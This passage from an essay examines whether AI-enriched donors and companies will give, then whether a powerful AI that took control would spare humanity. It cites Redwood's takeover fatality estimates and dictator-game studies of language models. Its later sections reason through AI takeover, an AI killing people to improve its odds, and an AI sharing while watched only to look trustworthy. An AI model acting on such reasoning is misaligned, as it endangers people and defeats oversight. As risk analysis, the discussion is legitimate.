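The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a registered charity so it could switch between different kinds of giving. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or politics. But moving shares into a subsidiary is a weaker commitment than handing them to an independent charity, because Anthropic still decides what happens to them. Canelakes reports that Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will start paying out.

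Most promises to give, including the founders' own, keep the share fixed as the giver gets richer, but the fund's share of Anthropic could grow. Each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, its board may add another 2% of the company to the fund. If each step requires a further 50% rise over the last, a hundredfold rise in value would allow eleven additions. Making all of them would take the fund from 5% of the company to 27%.

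### Three dollars for every one

Anthropic's staff have been able to give at a very low price because the company adds more stock when they donate theirs. How much it adds depends on when they joined.

| Joined Anthropic | Match for each dollar given | Most of their stock the match covers | Price of getting a dollar to charity | Largest matched gift from $10 million of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
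| 2024 or earlier | $3 | half | 25 cents | gives $5 million, charity gets $20 million |
| Later | $1 | a quarter | 50 cents | gives $2.5 million, charity gets $5 million |

Tax savings lower the cost of giving further. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that donors can save up to 73 cents in tax on each dollar they give. An early employee who saved that much would pay less than 7 cents for each dollar a charity received, about what the richest Americans paid in 1944. Most staff probably save less.

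About half of Anthropic's employees take part. TechCrunch, whose figures Canelakes cites, estimated that they had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the match would add $53 billion, at a share price of $95. If the match covers everything they pledged, about $15 billion of the $23 billion must have come from people with the better matching terms. On average, staff would pay 30 cents for each dollar charities receive.

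Other shareholders pay for the rest, because the match uses no cash but each new share leaves them with a smaller part of the company. By TechCrunch's figures, the match comes to about 3% of Anthropic. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company showed prospective investors the cost as a non-cash expense. The new shares carry no votes, so the match doesn't dilute anybody's control.

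We can't tell how much of the giving is due to the low price, although this case resembles the experiment we want, with newly rich people from an AI company, large sums and two different prices.

Early employees differ from later ones in too many ways for a clean comparison. They are richer because they got their stock when the company was worth much less. Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion in spring 2023 and about $1.5 trillion by the share sale. The match also covers twice as large a fraction of early employees' stock. They joined a small company with an uncertain future, perhaps for different reasons than people who joined a famous one, and some may have joined because of the match.

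Anthropic's staff as a whole are also unusual. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give a lot and to give where money does the most good. Such people might have given half their stock without a match. The founders can't use the match, yet they pledged 80%, more than the 50% that early staff can get matched.

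A fairer test would compare people hired in the last weeks of 2024 with people hired in the first weeks of 2025. The two groups should be similar apart from the match. If the first group gave a clearly larger share of their stock, the better terms would probably be the reason, though the cause could be the higher limit rather than the lower price. Anthropic has the data but hasn't published it.

Charities will have to wait for much of this money too. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some charities are getting ready anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has raised money to supply many more phones.

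Anthropic has also promised smaller sums in cash, including $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. Another $50 million is for charities around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 of that has gone to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local organisations.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of the company and appoints its board. At the end of 2025 the foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That stake makes the foundation the richest charity in the United States.

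The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about 0.025% of what it held. That is less damning than it sounds, because the foundation had its new stake for only two months of that year and shares in a private company are hard to sell.

Giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), drawing on a New York Times report, says the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The approved grants come to 0.6% of its holdings. If it paid out 5%, as the law requires of private foundations, it would spend more than $8 billion a year.

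The OpenAI Foundation's main promise is $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. In October 2026 it also gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grants for local services, arts groups and journalism. These may be good causes, but few of them resemble a guaranteed standard of living for everyone.

OpenAI's nonprofit existed before the company had investors, and it received its $167 billion stake when those investors got ordinary shares, so the stake also shouldn't be counted as a gift from the investors or staff.

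### Musk and other AI fortunes

Elon Musk owns a large part of SpaceX, which includes an AI company. He expects AI to make work optional and has talked about a "universal high income". He has also signed the Giving Pledge.

Musk has given little so far for someone so rich. According to a *Fortune* headline from November 2026, his foundation has $16 billion and he spends about an hour a week on it. That $16 billion is about 2% of his fortune, which was nearly $700 billion in January 2026. Most of what the foundation gave in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit. Fore also mentions reports that the investor Peter Thiel urged Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge.

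Musk calls philanthropy "very hard" (Fore, 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy 'very hard'*). People who give money away for a living partly agree. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically. But a donor who finds it hard could hire more people, or send cash to poor households through a charity that already knows how.

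Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so they wouldn't personally profit from it. Coefficient Giving, the organisation they founded, has directed more than $8 billion to charity since 2014. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for charities that help poor people cheaply. Theirs is the large AI fortune with the longest record of money reaching people, although most of it came from Facebook.

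### Proof of generosity, or an unusual group?

An optimist can point out that these promises are much bigger than what billionaires usually give, which is about 1.2% of their wealth a year. Anthropic's founders made their promise before most of the money arrived and did not withdraw it afterward. About half of the company's staff are giving too. Stripe's Nan Ransohoff estimates that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, or about 12% of the cost of ending extreme poverty.

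Anthropic's success also counts against the worry that generous people lose races. But its founders pledged to give later, which cost them nothing during the race. They still had all their shares, and the pledge may have helped them hire people who cared about giving.

A pessimist can reply that most of the money comes from a single company with an unusual culture. Its seven founders chose to work together and made the same promise at the same time, so they are closer to one example of a generous owner than to seven. Musk is far richer than all seven combined but has promised a smaller share of his fortune, at least half, under the Giving Pledge. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

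The pessimist has the better argument for now. The promises show that some people who get rich from AI want to give most of their wealth away, but not what the typical owner would do. They also don't show that cheaper help led these donors to promise more, because outside the staff match they face about the same price of giving as other rich Americans. The first real test will come in 2027, when the founders are free to give.

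### Promising before the money arrives

A founder can back out of a voluntary pledge just when it becomes expensive. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way around this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, measured as a share of everything the world produces. Here is the example they give of what a company might owe:

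| Profits, as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Signing costs a company very little today because it will probably never have to pay. With world output at $128 trillion, it would owe nothing until its profits passed $128 billion a year. Anthropic's entire revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Signing might also win a company some goodwill from its staff, the public and governments.

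Suppose world output has grown a hundredfold and one company's profits equal 10% of it. The company would owe 1.8% of world output, nearly three times the cost of the $10,000 floor. If ten companies each made 1% instead, total profits would be the same, but together they would owe only 0.09% of world output, about a seventh of the floor's cost. A clause meant to pay for a floor would therefore need higher rates in the lower bands.

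No AI company is known to have adopted the clause, though OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond investors' limits was to go to the nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI reorganised and replaced those limits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit got a stake that is worth a lot now, instead of a claim that would have paid out only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. That may be a good trade for charity if OpenAI does moderately well, but the nonprofit will have given up most of the windfall if OpenAI ends up producing much of the world's output.

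A signed contract would be harder to change than OpenAI's structure was, but a company could still try to hide its profits in subsidiaries, or spend them all on more machines, leaving none to share. Someone would then have to take it to court, which should work against a company that is merely very rich, but might not work against one whose AI had made it more powerful than the government that runs the courts.

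## Would AI systems themselves help people when it costs them little?

The people who run AI companies may not stay in charge of the systems they build. If an AI system ended up deciding how to use the machines, it would have made no pledge to give, would get no tax deduction for giving, and would perhaps have nobody to impress. Whether it helped anyone would depend on the goals it had acquired in training.

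Some people find even this case fairly hopeful. They make the same argument as for slightly generous billionaires, but with much smaller numbers.

### What has to be true

The argument has four premises:

1. A powerful AI gives at least some weight to what existing people want.
2. Helping them takes a minute part of its resources.
3. It has no other use for that part that it values more.
4. Nothing else it wants gives it a reason to harm people or leave them to die.

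If all four are true, the AI helps. The first three come down to one condition. The AI helps if

w × B > V

Here w is the weight the AI puts on people's wellbeing, B is how much the help benefits them, and V is the value to the AI of the best other use of the same resources.

Suppose an AI controls a trillion units of resources, and each unit it uses for its own projects is worth one point to it. Keeping everyone alive benefits people by 8 billion points, one per person.

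| Weight on people's wellbeing | Value of helping, to the AI | If helping takes 1,000 units | If helping takes 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 points | helps | helps |
| One in a billion | 8 points | doesn't help | helps |
| Zero | nothing | doesn't help | doesn't help |
| Below zero | a loss | doesn't help | doesn't help |

When the share of its resources needed to help falls from a billionth to a trillionth, the AI with a weight of one in a billion starts to help. An AI with a weight of zero has a threshold of zero, so it still doesn't help.

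In the table, the AI's preferences form a single score, so it helps people only if that scores higher than any other use of the same resources. But an AI might instead divide its resources among its preferences. If a billionth went to kindness, that would be 1,000 units, enough to keep everyone alive even if doing so took the higher amount in the table.

The AI with a budget spends the same share on others whatever help costs, which means it has an elasticity of substitution of 1 in the formula for dividing money between oneself and others. The AI with a single score maximises a total in which other people count for almost nothing. A tiny amount of care is much safer to rely on in the first kind of AI, but nobody knows which kind a powerful AI would resemble.

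### How likely is slight care?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks it quite plausible that an AI would care slightly about weak creatures. By this he means that it would make a trivial effort to give them what they want, but no big sacrifice.

Christiano's main evidence is people. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the wishes of whatever weak creatures happen to exist, while some pessimists seem sure that AI would spend less than a trillionth. Since humans are the only very capable minds anyone has seen, he finds it strange to be confident that the next ones will be a million times less kind.

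He also expects an AI's preferences to be a messy mixture. The more separate drives it has, the better the chance that at least one favours people, and training would do almost nothing to remove a drive that takes almost no resources to satisfy. AI systems also learn by imitating people, who are somewhat kind, and get rewarded for treating people well.

Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He also accepts one argument against his view. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans became very clever, but developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. If kindness often made the systems perform worse in that training, it would eventually disappear.

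There is some evidence that AI preferences are messy. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, and that developers don't seem to have intended all of them. When the models had to choose between questions from real people and questions meant as leisure, they chose leisure. This supports Christiano's argument a little, because it shows that training can produce preferences nobody planned, but these particular preferences have nothing to do with looking after people.

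Nate Soares, who also works on AI safety, thinks making an AI care slightly about people would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, or getting an AI to want what its makers intend. In his view, the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing at all. "Help existing people get what they want" can mean many things, most of which wouldn't look like help to us. Soares does accept that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way.

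Soares also doubts that people are as kind as Christiano believes. He says he might pay $5 to give every fish what it wanted, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. Both options are kinds of help, and they cost the same. A fall in price makes both cheaper, so it doesn't favour the kind the fish would choose.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, suspects that a mind that thought about kindness for long enough would stop favouring existing creatures over better ones it could create. Christiano replies that this amounts to a prediction about what people would come to believe after enough reflection, and he doubts they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures.

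Christiano is right that near-certainty that AI systems would have no kindness is hard to defend. Humans are our only example of very capable minds, and they show some kindness. One example is thin evidence, but we have no example of a very capable mind without any kindness. The human example is weaker evidence that an AI would care about us in particular, because people love dogs but ignore ants, and an AI could treat humans like either. The best reason to expect it to care about us is that AI systems learn mostly from what humans have written.

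### Forty-one stones and 800 gigawatts

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. On the book's website, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* argues that an AI would need a reason to preserve us even if doing so took few resources, because it could do countless other things just as easily. Similarly, you could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort, but you almost certainly don't.

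The same page gives an estimate of the power needed to feed humanity. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off around 380 trillion trillion watts, so an AI that captured all of it could feed everyone with about two parts in a million billion of that power, before any losses in making the food. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI still wouldn't do this unless it cared about feeding everyone more than about anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts.

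The example of the stones shows what happens if w is zero, but it isn't evidence that w would be zero. Ants are a better comparison. Very few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill, even though it would cost almost nothing and many people feel kindly towards animals.

Perhaps most people have never thought of it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, similarly argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that people and organisations are very bad at getting round to tiny priorities that need few resources but don't fit with their other work. An AI running a vast industrial project might be better at this, because it could assign a small part of itself to the job.

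How much an AI would have to give up also depends on what it is trying to preserve. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Leaving all of that light for Earth would mean giving up more than 200,000 times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar panels, it would also have to keep a gap in them that followed Earth around its orbit, and direct the panels' waste heat away from Earth. An AI with only a weak preference for keeping people alive might give up less by moving them indoors and using the planet for something else.

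### Delay, conflict and danger

For an AI, the main downside of sparing people is probably delay rather than energy. Redwood's notes estimate how many people would die if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. According to the notes, avoiding killing people would slow such an AI's industrial expansion a little, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

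Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, so a short delay loses very few of them. Redwood estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually use. Keeping people only as computer copies of their minds might use a trillionth of those resources.

Those figures assume a patient AI. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose nearly 1% of the total value from a month's delay, which is almost nine million times a billionth. Competition could also increase the loss. If several AI systems were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, one that stopped to protect people might lose a large part of what it would otherwise have won.

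An AI could have to give up even more to spare people during the takeover itself. Suppose it has a 98% chance of winning if it spares people and a 99% chance if it kills most of them. Sparing them then means an expected loss of 1% of everything it could win, which is ten million times a billionth. A very slight preference for human survival could easily be enough to make the AI accept a month's delay but too weak to make it accept this loss.

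Survivors might remain dangerous. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligent AI might build another, which could become a real rival to the first. Watching them closely enough to prevent that might take more effort than getting rid of them.

Redwood thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them, or it might expect someone else, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing them. Redwood also sees about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough to protect people from the AI's industrial expansion. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that the AI has a slight motive and that it is enough to protect people.

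The 70% depends heavily on the first of these numbers. A reader who commented on the notes put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10% to 15%, counting the same outside rewards. Using that figure lowers the 70% to about 10%.

Overall, Redwood expects about half of all people to die if AI takes over, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk, the takeover itself for 5, and AI systems that actively want people dead for 4. Redwood calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the exact figures are rough. But they show how someone can think AI systems will probably be slightly kind and still expect billions of deaths.

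### The wrong kind of care

An AI might be fond of people and still harm them, as people have done with pugs. People feed pugs, house them and pay their vets' bills, but have also bred them into a shape that leaves many of them struggling to breathe.

The condition for helping doesn't specify whether B is the benefit as people would judge it or as the AI judges it. The AI acts on its own judgement, so it could count something as help that people would not. Redwood's notes describe an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which the notes classify as a kind of death. The commenter imagines an AI that fills its computers with crude imitations of humans who praise its work all day.

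Even an AI that sincerely tried to give people what they want could badly harm them. Soares imagines an AI that grants people's wishes and leaves only the most careful people alive and well. It also isn't clear what granting a baby's wishes would mean.

Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally stop and try something else. An AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human wishes to notice that people don't want to be killed. Soares replies that people could agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

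An AI that cares about people in a distorted way becomes more dangerous as acting on that care takes fewer resources. If it wants to redesign people, it will do so once it can spare the resources. An indifferent AI would behave the same as before. But indifference could still kill everyone, so distorted care is worse only if it leads to something worse than death, such as lives people would hate and couldn't escape.

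Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with preferences about humans would probably treat them badly. Redwood thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people alive today. But the same reasoning makes the kind of care people hope for less likely, since it is just as specific. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares became slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

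### AI models in sharing games

Researchers have tested AI models with many of the games they use to study human generosity. An old test is the most useful here because it covered a wide range in how much the giver had to give up to help the recipient. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between itself and a stranger. A point could be worth up to ten times as much to one of them as to the other. GPT-3.5 made 25 such decisions, and the researchers repeated the series 100 times.

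They then fitted the same formula that economists use for people. GPT-3.5 put a weight of 0.512 on its own money, so it cared about the stranger almost as much as about itself. In a matching experiment with Americans, the weight was 0.735. The elasticity of substitution works out at about 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for the people, so both spent more on giving as it got cheaper. These are the outlays that the fitted formulas imply:

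| Price of getting a dollar to the stranger | GPT-3.5's outlay | People's outlay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7% | 7% |
| $1 | 48% | 18% |
| 50 cents | 66% | 23% |
| 10 cents | 92% | 40% |

If an AI controller behaved like this, it would be extremely generous when it had to give up little to help. The tested AI's choices were also more consistent than people's. In 81 of the 100 series, no decision contradicted another.

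Then Chen and colleagues changed the wording to give the number of points a dollar cost, instead of the number of dollars a point was worth. The possible splits were the same, but GPT-3.5 stopped responding sensibly to price. On a scale where −1 means always shifting towards whichever person's money is cheaper, GPT-3.5 had scored −0.95, and people about −0.68. With the new wording, GPT-3.5 scored +0.27, so it tended slightly to shift the wrong way. People also became less consistent, but less so than GPT-3.5.

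Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have defaulted to an even split when the question was unfamiliar, because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in its training text. A model that cared about the stranger would have had no reason to choose differently when the researchers wrote the prices differently.

Some models from before GPT-3.5 became popular shared much less. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent* (2023) reports that three of OpenAI's weaker models typically shared 1% of their money or less in the dictator game. But these models were also bad at getting money for themselves when nobody else was involved, so they may have been unable to handle the task.

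Later models mostly split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight of these models, including small versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, using ten neutral wordings of the question. When Grok, Gemini and Llama did not split the money equally, they often gave most of it away. Qwen was the most likely to keep it.

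Some of the models behaved consistently, but Gemini gave away much more when Einwiller and colleagues called the money "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin", which is the same thing. Gemini also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people usually become less generous. Several other companies' models became more generous when the researchers used the long background instructions written for DeepSeek's chatbot.

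Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tried ten models whose files anyone can download. They sometimes asked a model to advise a player in the dictator game, sometimes told it to take on that player's role, and sometimes spoke to it directly as one of the two people dividing the money. Here are the estimated gifts for six of the models when they didn't have to explain their choice:

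| Model | Advising the giver | Playing the giver's role | Addressed as the giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of these models shared nearly half when they played the giver but advised others in the same position to share almost nothing. This matters for how generous human owners will be, since they may well ask an AI for advice. The size of the pot made almost no difference to any of the models.

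Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer a buyer a discount but did best by offering none. The models' gifts fell towards zero. This doesn't reflect very badly on the models, because hardly any human trader would give a bank a discount out of generosity. But it suggests that the models share when a question seems to be about sharing, and an AI running an economy might mostly face decisions that look like trades.

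Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It gave away 46% of $100 by default, 49% when told it was generous and 22% when told it was selfish. They note that the default is close to earlier findings, including those of Mei and colleagues (2024), who compared chatbots with people.

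Zhang and colleagues then found patterns of activity inside the model that differed between its generous and selfish states. Strengthening the generous pattern made the model give more, and reversing it made the model give less. This worked both when giving the other player a dollar cost the model 25 cents and when it cost $4. The same adjustment hardly affected the model's answers to arithmetic puzzles. So in this model at least, anyone who can edit its internal activity can make it more or less generous without changing the price of giving.

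Other recent tests bear on the question less directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering gave more in the dictator game after researchers put them in a sad frame of mind. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that five leading models made very different choices in social games. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), five of nine current models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, more readily chose a safe payment over a gamble when a person would get the result than when they would get it themselves. Those five models treat a person's interests differently from their own, but their caution with someone else's money doesn't show that they would give away their own.

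Leading chatbots also tend to name charities that save lives in poor countries when asked where they would donate money. That is a better answer than many people would give, but the question is hypothetical, and the chatbots may act differently with real money.

### Gifts that cost the giver nothing

An AI model that gives away $50 in a dictator game loses nothing, because it never had the money and couldn't have spent it. In the condition for helping, V is zero, so any weight above zero is enough to make the model share. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model cares about people as much as about itself or only a billionth as much.

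The equal splits don't even rule out a weight of zero. Einwiller and colleagues list several possible reasons for them, including that the models have no interests of their own to sacrifice and that an even split is a safe answer.

Imaginary money seemed to matter less in Espín and Jorrat's experiment, but people know what a pound could buy and can at least imagine missing it.

Developers also train models to give answers that people like, and people like sharing. Cook and colleagues think this probably explains some of the generosity. The models they tested also seemed to recognise the game. When Phi 4 explained its offer, it cited game theory findings on which offers people accept. It may have treated the offer as a test question about fairness rather than a decision about money.

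This training could still affect what AI systems do when the stakes are real, because a habit of sharing that began as good manners might persist. Christiano lists pressure to appear kind as one way real kindness could arise. But an AI with quite different goals would also share imaginary money while people were watching, since it would lose nothing and look trustworthy.

A better experiment would make the model give up something it appears to want. *AI Revealed Preferences* suggests using leisure questions, which models prefer to the ones people really ask. Researchers could let a model give up some of its leisure questions to help a stranger, and vary how much help the stranger gets for each one. If the model gave up questions when each one provided a lot of help but not when it provided a little, however researchers worded the offer, they could start to estimate its w. But people could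 still retrain the model or switch it off, so it would have a reason to be generous that an AI in full control would not.
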